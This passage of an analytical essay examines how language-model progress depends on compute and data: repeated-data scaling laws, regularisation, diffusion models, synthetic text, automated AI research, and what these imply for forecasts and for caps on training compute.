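$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that the constant $R^{*}$ is about 15 for ordinary language models, a figure cited in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025). At that value, four passes over a text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, so early repeats are nearly as good as new data. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much fresh text, and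 more passes can never raise this above 16 times. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code could stretch the data supply by another factor of two.

At the growth rates above, four passes postpone the shortage by about two years.

The formula implies that an extra pass over the data never hurts, but Kim and colleagues found that loss on new text rises as a model overfits if training continues long enough. They point out that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the overfitted runs when they fitted the formula.

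Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that allows for overfitting. They separate the number of unique examples $D$ from the total number of examples seen $T$, which includes repeats:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{cN^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the predicted loss can't exceed it. The last term in $h$ is the overfitting error, which grows with model size and shrinks with the number of unique examples. A fixed collection of text therefore has a best model size, and larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. The formula had a lower typical error than every rival in 16 of 18 tests on larger runs, which covered nine datasets, including images and physics simulations. Developers can also use it to weigh the price of data against the price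 of compute. As data gets more expensive, the best plan shifts to fewer unique examples and more passes over them.

### Using abundant compute to save text

Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer with unlimited compute could do with a fixed amount of text. They used 200 million tokens of web text. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained on that much text would have only 10 million parameters. After they tuned the number of parameters and passes over the text, their baseline, an ordinary Llama-style transformer, reached a loss of 3.75. Making the model larger soon stopped helping, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

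The main problem was weak regularisation, which means restraining a model so that it doesn't memorise its training text. Developers commonly use weight decay, a method that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best setting for the larger models in this experiment was 3.2. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew:

$$L(N) = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

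Here $N$ is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43, and the baseline would need 2.29 times as much text to match that.

Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. A group of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size, possibly because different models learn different patterns from the same text. For an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, they project a loss of 3.17 and a data saving of 5.17×. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved a data saving of 3.75×.

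If each of the five models read the text 16 times, as the researchers' rule of thumb implies, achieving these savings took about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP of training compute, roughly 11,000 times as much as one pass with a 10-million-parameter model. At the growth rates above, even the full projected saving would postpone a data shortage by only about two and a half years.

The researchers found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to persist at larger scale. But large models use thousands of times more text, and the projections rely on fitting curves to the limits of other curves.

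They also tested their methods by training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, further on mathematical text. A group of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 across three maths tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the single model used the dataset developers' original settings. Better settings and repeated passes over the data were enough to raise a single model's score on the smaller dataset from 30.6 to 35.8.

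### Diffusion language models

Some researchers change the training task instead. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. It generates text by starting with hidden tokens and filling them in over several steps.

This task gives a model more practice from the same text. In "Marta put the kettle on the stove", an autoregressive model has to predict the same words from the same context on every pass. A diffusion model can be given any of 127 combinations of hidden words, so it seldom repeats the same exercise. However, it learns more slowly from each pass.

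Earlier comparisons suggested that diffusion models need 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones. Prabhudesai and colleagues objected that those comparisons couldn't show whether diffusion models need more compute or more data. When they limited the amount of unique text, autoregressive models led at first but soon stopped improving, and diffusion models overtook them. The compute required for diffusion models to overtake grew as a power of the number of unique tokens.

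*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni et al., 2025) found the same crossover. Its largest test compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models that each processed 1.5 trillion tokens, which takes about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ formula. With abundant unique text, the autoregressive models kept their lead. The crossover came later with more or better text and earlier with larger models. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) speculates that larger models cross over earlier because they have more capacity to pick up shortcuts in the text.

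*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the saving mainly to the random hiding of tokens, so the diffusion task itself may not be responsible. Autoregressive models trained with dropout and weight decay used limited text at least as well as diffusion models. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the usual weight decay is far too weak for repeated text. An autoregressive model with standard settings is therefore a poor baseline for judging diffusion.

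So the standard way of training transformers loses its advantage when text is scarce, but these experiments give little reason to think the transformer itself does. Kim and colleagues got their savings from ordinary transformers, and the diffusion models also rely on attention. Diffusion may even suit attention better than recurrence, because an attention layer can easily use the text on both sides of a hidden word, while a recurrent layer needs a second pass in the other direction. These studies don't show how a hybrid would compare with a well-regularised transformer after many passes through the same text. The Olmo experiments that found a lower $B$ for hybrids used much more text per parameter than Kim and colleagues did.

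### Training on text that models write

Generating synthetic text is another way to turn compute into training data. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The second model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the original text.

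This is surprising because the first model had no other source of information. It may happen because the second model combines what it learns from the first with what it learns from the original text, much like averaging two models. A group of eight models had a loss of 3.32, and a single model trained partly on the group's output reached 3.36 with an eighth of the parameters.

Keeping the original text in the mixture seems to matter. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models got worse when trained on other models' output, and Forethought notes that purely synthetic text often does worse than mixtures that include human writing. The positive results also come from a very small dataset. They show that synthetic text can help a model learn more from existing data, but not that it can replace trillions of tokens of new writing.

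Synthetic text can be better than its source when something other than the model checks it. For example, a program can test whether code runs or a mathematical answer is right, so developers can keep only the successful attempts. Forethought argues that this allows training data to exceed human quality, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The argument is weaker for skills such as research judgement, which have no quick test.

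### Architecture and the returns to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The model generates its own training text, so a shortage of web text matters less than a shortage of suitable tasks. An architecture could make this training more efficient by reducing the compute each attempt takes or by helping the model learn more from each one.

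The effect on cost is easier to estimate. Designs with a small key-value cache reduce cost most on long attempts. If only a quarter of MiniMax-M2's layers used full attention, the data fetched for each token at its maximum text length would fall from 69 GB (49 GB of cache and 20 GB of parameters) to about 32 GB. A chip serving one user could then generate tokens roughly twice as fast. The saving would be smaller for shorter attempts, and for Olmo Hybrid, immature software more than cancelled it.

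The evidence on learning per attempt is much weaker. Olmo Hybrid's weak mathematics score after its last training stage may only reflect data and methods developed for Olmo 3. Theory doesn't clearly favour either design. Reinforcement learning can train a transformer to write out the steps that a recurrent layer would track in its memory. A hybrid might need fewer written steps, or it might lose details that it needs later in a long attempt. The existing results are too confounded to show which effect is larger, or whether the transformer's advantage in pretraining carries over to reinforcement learning.

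## What the evidence implies for forecasts and policy

In the LSTM experiments, the transformer's gain over the LSTM seems to grow with compute. This suggests that compute and algorithms are linked, though forecasts and policy proposals often treat them as separate sources of progress whose effects multiply. If the gains from other important inventions also grow with compute, slower growth in compute would slow progress in software too, and a rule that limits one would affect the other.

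### Forecasts when compute growth slows

Suppose that better software has tripled efficiency every year while training compute has grown 4× a year. If some of the efficiency gain came from using the same methods at larger scale, that part will stop when compute stops growing. A forecast that assumes efficiency will keep tripling after that would be too high.

Forethought uses an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much of the efficiency gain depended on compute growth. With actual compute growth, efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it would have risen only 155×, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch to the transformer, so later progress at fixed compute would have been much slower.

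The current version of the study has lower totals but implies a similar slowdown. Its totals are about 76× at small scale and 3,360× at 2023 scale. Since $\ln 76/\ln 3{,}360 = 0.53$, progress at small scale was about half as fast. The true ratio is probably below 0.53, because the 76× includes allowances for better data and tokenizers but the 3,360× does not.

The table shows what this means for effective compute (training compute multiplied by efficiency) if half of the past tripling, on a logarithmic scale, depended on compute growing 4× a year:

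| Yearly growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute if software progress is independent | Growth in effective compute if half of it depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 12× | 12× |
| 1.5× | 4.5× | 3.0× |
| None | 3× | 1.7× |

After five years without compute growth, the two assumptions give totals of about 240× and 16×.

The strongest reply is that these results concern pretraining loss, while much recent progress has come from data and post-training. Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Some gains from data may shrink with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that filtering helps when compute is limited but that with enough compute it is best not to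 filter at all.

Reinforcement learning probably works better in larger models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. In 64 attempts at a task, a model that succeeds once in 10 tries will succeed about six times, while one that succeeds once in 100,000 tries will almost always fail every time and learn nothing. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to grow with scale for this reason, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how they change with compute. The prediction of a slowdown is therefore much better supported for pretraining than for AI progress as a whole.

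Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated how much pretraining progress depends on scale. They treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant 2×, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. The gain is 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one study and 20× at only $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other, so its size is very uncertain.

Future software progress could also be faster than past rates imply. Forethought suggests that larger compute budgets may let researchers find and use algorithms that were useless or invisible at smaller scales. Past rates would be better evidence of how much progress remains if all useful algorithms worked equally well at every scale. The newly available algorithms could yield more or less progress than earlier ones, so forecasters have reason to widen their estimates of software progress as well as lower them.

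### Whether the switch from LSTMs was a jump

Both those who expect AI to advance gradually and those who expect sudden leaps have had to account for the transformer. In a 2021 debate, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the gradual side, said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute. He also expected big wins to become rarer as the field grew. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to advance through a few large insights, said he expected more wins as big as the transformer.

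Christiano at first dismissed the switch from LSTMs to transformers as too small to count as a leap. He said he would be surprised by an innovation that turned a method that didn't scale into one that did. Later in the debate, he estimated from the original transformer results that the new design had cut translation compute by about 100× for English to German and 10× for English to French, and he accepted this as evidence against his view. A commenter who redid the calculation got results ranging from no gain to more than 300×, depending on the models compared.

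The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the transformer was the kind of innovation Christiano had described. Gwern argued that LSTMs stopped making good use of extra compute at about 100 million parameters, citing Kaplan and colleagues' curves and the difference in slope that Droppo and Elibol found for speech. Gwern thought that without the transformer, developers would have tried a bigger recurrent network, seen little improvement and stopped scaling.

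Christiano replied that such a switch would cause a sudden leap only if developers already had far more compute than the old method could use. If existing methods stopped improving at $10^{25}$ FLOP while researchers were already using $10^{30}$, a new design with a gain of more than tenfold could transform the field at once. He didn't think the transformer had arrived in such conditions. He also thought Gwern was too confident about what would have happened without it, because LSTMs with attention were already popular.

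Later evidence weakens Gwern's claim that LSTMs would have stopped improving. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM curve keeps falling, though less steeply than the transformer's, so Gwern's point about the slope has held up better. Researchers had also reported regular power laws for LSTM language models in December 2017. *ParaRNN* trained adapted LSTMs with 7 billion parameters, but these benefited from years of later research, so they don't show what a developer could have built in 2018.

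Both sides can be partly right, because a sudden change of method can have a gradual effect. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grew with compute, so one invention can look like years of steady progress.

A smooth historical curve of AI progress is weak evidence that discoveries come in small steps. But the transformer is also weak evidence for a sudden leap in the future, because much of its advantage appeared only as developers built bigger computers. A sudden leap is more likely if a new design arrives when developers already have enough compute to get most of its benefit.

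### When automated research would speed itself up

If AI systems could do all AI research, they might improve the software that runs them, which would let them do more research on the same chips. Whether this process accelerates depends on the returns to research, usually written $r$. Each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$.

Let $R$ be the total research so far and $A$ the efficiency of the software, so that $A \propto R^r$. With a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to work, so new research arrives at a rate proportional to $A$:

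$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto R^{\,r}$$

Each doubling of $R$ then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If $r = 1.4$, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, an unlimited number of doublings would take only about four years, so some limit that isn't in the model would have to stop the process. If $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. This is a simplification, partly because most estimates of $r$ are based on the compute needed to train models, not to run them.

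Ho reports that published estimates of $r$ lie on both sides of 1. Many of them are based on software efficiency improving 3× a year, but his best guess is 10×, and he thinks using that figure would raise the estimates several-fold. If $r$ is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research, the estimates would rise by less, a factor of $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1.

Scale dependence, by contrast, lowers $r$. In existing models, software progress comes from research effort, sometimes combined with the compute used for experiments, but Ho knows of none that includes the growth of training runs. In a software-only acceleration, training runs could grow only slowly, because the number of chips would barely change. Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks estimates that if holding training compute constant would halve the rate of progress, $r$ would also halve, and that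 this could very plausibly block an acceleration.

The two corrections almost cancel out. The faster rate of progress would raise an original estimate of 1.2 to 2.5, and the halving would bring it back down to about 1.3. But the result is very uncertain because the corrections may not apply to the same progress. If most of the 10× comes from data and post-training that don't need larger training runs, halving the whole estimate is too pessimistic. If the rate rose only recently, when developers were also spending much more on research, the correction for faster progress is too optimistic.

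Ho now considers a software-driven acceleration less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives roughly a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year.

Scale dependence might help an acceleration instead of preventing it, mainly because of designs that haven't been discovered yet. Forethought points out that if training runs reached $10^{32}$ FLOP before AI took over research, AI systems might find algorithms that offer little at $10^{27}$. Compute would then stay constant, but at a level where human researchers had explored few of the possibilities. Ho replies that if such powerful designs were easy to find, people would probably have found them already. This argument is more persuasive for designs that work at today's scale than for designs that need amounts of compute nobody has yet had.

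Replacing the transformer could also make AI systems temporarily worse at doing research, which Forethought's data essay calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models have learned about transformers from many human-written papers, tutorials and programs, and none of these would exist at first for a new architecture. Developers could have AI write similar material, or they could improve how models learn from a few examples, but either would take time and compute. The essay predicts that this would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

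Moonshot AI credits an early version of Kimi K3 with optimising chip programs. This is one of the few relevant pieces of evidence about AI-led research, but it is weak evidence that AI can find the next transformer, because programs are easier to check than architectures. A test can quickly show whether a program gives the right output and runs faster. To compare two architectures, researchers have to train both at several scales and tune each one fairly, and the results are still hard to interpret, as the LSTM experiments show.

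### From language models to a different kind of AI

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses the history of language models to argue about a future kind of AI that isn't a language model. He contrasts two views of machine-learning research. The first is that people quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow once they know what kind of system they are building. The second is that many possible improvements together save orders of magnitude of compute but take thousands of person-years to find.

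Byrnes estimates that changes to the learning method since the transformer have improved compute efficiency by at most about 10×, and thinks this supports the first view. If that view also holds for a future paradigm, developers could reach most of its potential soon after discovering it. He expects such a paradigm to need very little compute and no large training dataset, so researchers could test ideas much faster than with language models. He therefore expects a sudden move from early versions to superintelligence.

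The language-model record supports only part of this argument. It suggests that refinements to a successful architecture have been modest, but it gives no reason to expect the next paradigm to need little compute. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, and developers needed trillions of tokens to reach its present abilities. The forecast of a sudden change depends mostly on Byrnes's separate reasons for expecting a low-compute paradigm. He says the analogy isn't very strong evidence.

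The transformer's history also shows that developers may be far from the best design without knowing it. In *you could have invented transformers*, Gwern says that researchers found the architecture through a huge amount of trial and error. Byrnes's first view allows for this because it sets paradigm shifts aside, but progress could be fast after a discovery even if the discovery itself takes a long time.

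### Who can discover designs that need scale

Developers with little compute may reject a design that does badly in small tests but well in large ones. Josephson argues that this gives large companies a research advantage. From a survey of earlier work and tests on a small model, he concludes that the largest advances depended on compute and accounted for perhaps 99% of the cumulative efficiency gain. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas have the opposite problem and look good only at small scale.

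The transformer is a poor example of a design that only large developers could have discovered. Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of about 6× or more with some of the smallest compute budgets in their study, using eight GPUs for three days, although Josephson describes the benefits as minimal or absent at small scale. A small laboratory could have seen that the transformer was better and that its scaling curve was steeper, but it couldn't have seen whether the curve would stay steep at budgets a million times larger.

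Other comparisons do support Josephson's concern. Researchers who tested only small models would have favoured LSTMs for speech and Mamba-2 over the transformer for text, and would have found nothing wrong with the Kaplan rule for dividing compute.

Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though very few training runs now reach the largest scale. Josephson replies that "small" has changed meaning. An experiment on hundreds of modern chips is small compared with a leading model's training run, but most independent researchers can't afford it. In the Qwen team's test of hybrids, for example, each of the three models took about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ formula, more than 40,000 times as much as the largest run in the LSTM experiment.

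Large developers also benefit more from a scale-dependent design after it is published. The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows 2.4× with each tenfold rise in compute. If two developers both use transformers and one has 100 times the compute of the other, the larger developer's gain is therefore $2.4^2$, or about 5.8, times as large. To match their transformers with LSTMs, the larger developer would need about 580 times as much compute as the smaller one.

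These advantages don't prevent smaller developers from competing. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, took 2.8 million GPU-hours for its final training run, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson credits DeepSeek's strong results to several algorithmic improvements, the most important of which worked best at scale. He therefore expects restrictions on chip exports to slow the discovery of such methods without stopping progress. But the final-run figure excludes the compute used in earlier experiments, so the comparison understates how much compute it takes to find the right methods.

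This evidence suggests that compute helps its owners more in confirming and exploiting new designs than in thinking of them. Open publication reduces this advantage because it lets smaller developers skip failed designs. If leading companies keep their large-scale results secret, each competitor has to pay for its own tests.

### Caps on training compute

Some proposals to prevent the premature development of superintelligence would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a model. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement with a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. The agreement's authors assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so developers could soon train more capable models without exceeding the cap. They therefore also recommend banning some AI research, although they acknowledge that such bans are controversial and normally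 a bad idea.

Forethought argues that the cap would hold better than its proposers expect. If many efficiency gains appeared only because training runs kept growing, a cap would also stop most of those gains, and banning research would be less necessary.

How much longer the cap would last depends on the rate of progress at fixed compute. The table gives the time until a developer limited to $10^{24}$ FLOP could match a model that took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4:

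| Yearly efficiency gain under the cap | Basis for the rate | Time to match the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | Ho's best guess for all software progress | 2.7 years |
| 3× | The rate assumed in the proposed agreement | 5.7 years |
| 1.7× | Half that rate on a logarithmic scale | 11 years |
| 1.3× | Byrnes's estimate for learning methods since 2018 | 24 years |

If Forethought is right to halve the estimated rate of progress, the cap lasts twice as long. But the halving applies to the kind of progress the LSTM experiments measured. If data and post-training keep improving at fixed compute, even half of Ho's rate on a logarithmic scale would let developers reach the target in 5.4 years, about as fast as the agreement's drafters feared. A training cap also leaves developers free to spend more compute when they run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer. How long a cap lasts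 therefore depends at least as much on data, post-training and the compute used to run models as on architecture.

A new architecture that was efficient at small scale would weaken the cap much faster. If it gave a hundredfold gain at $10^{24}$ FLOP, developers could immediately match what present designs do with $10^{26}$ without breaking the rule. The cap also wouldn't prevent researchers from discovering such a design. The experiments that measured the transformer's advantage over the LSTM used at most about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per run, one five-millionth of the proposed limit. Josephson argues more generally that efficiency gains available at small scale make it hard to choose a compute threshold for regulation.

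None of the transformer's current rivals shows signs of being a hundred times more compute-efficient. The best hybrids reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, even after years of work by well-funded teams. A hundredfold gain therefore looks unlikely soon, but automated research could make one more likely by testing many more designs. If researchers had to report their results, regulators could lower the compute cap when small experiments reveal a large gain. A fixed cap without such reporting would rely on nobody finding a far more efficient architecture.

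### Slowing algorithms while compute grows

Another approach is to let training runs grow while restraining algorithmic progress. Forethought cites *AI 2040*, a plan in which the largest runs grow from $10^{26}$ FLOP to $10^{32}$ in 2035. Forethought doubts this would work, because larger runs make good algorithms more valuable and easier to notice. For example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

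Suppose a new design only matches current ones at $10^{26}$ FLOP, but its advantage grows as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, by 2.4× for every tenfold increase in compute. At $10^{32}$ FLOP, its gain would be $2.4^6$, or about 190×. A developer could find it without a full-size run, because a test with 1% of that compute would show a gain of 33×. It would be much harder for such a design to stay secret or undiscovered in 2035 than today.

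A policy can still restrict the use of an algorithm even if it can't stop people from discovering it. Few organisations could afford a run of $10^{32}$ FLOP, and inspectors could require each of them to use approved methods. That would take much closer supervision than measuring compute, since a change in architecture may be only a few lines of code. The example also assumes that another design with a steeper slope exists. The xLSTM and the Olmo hybrid both do well against the transformer, but neither shows a clear gain that grows with compute.

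An architecture that worked well at small scale would undermine this approach more than it would undermine a cap. Inspectors would have to watch everyone who could run small experiments, and any discovery they missed could immediately be used on computers far larger than today's. Under a cap, each training run that used the discovery would still be limited to $10^{24}$ FLOP.
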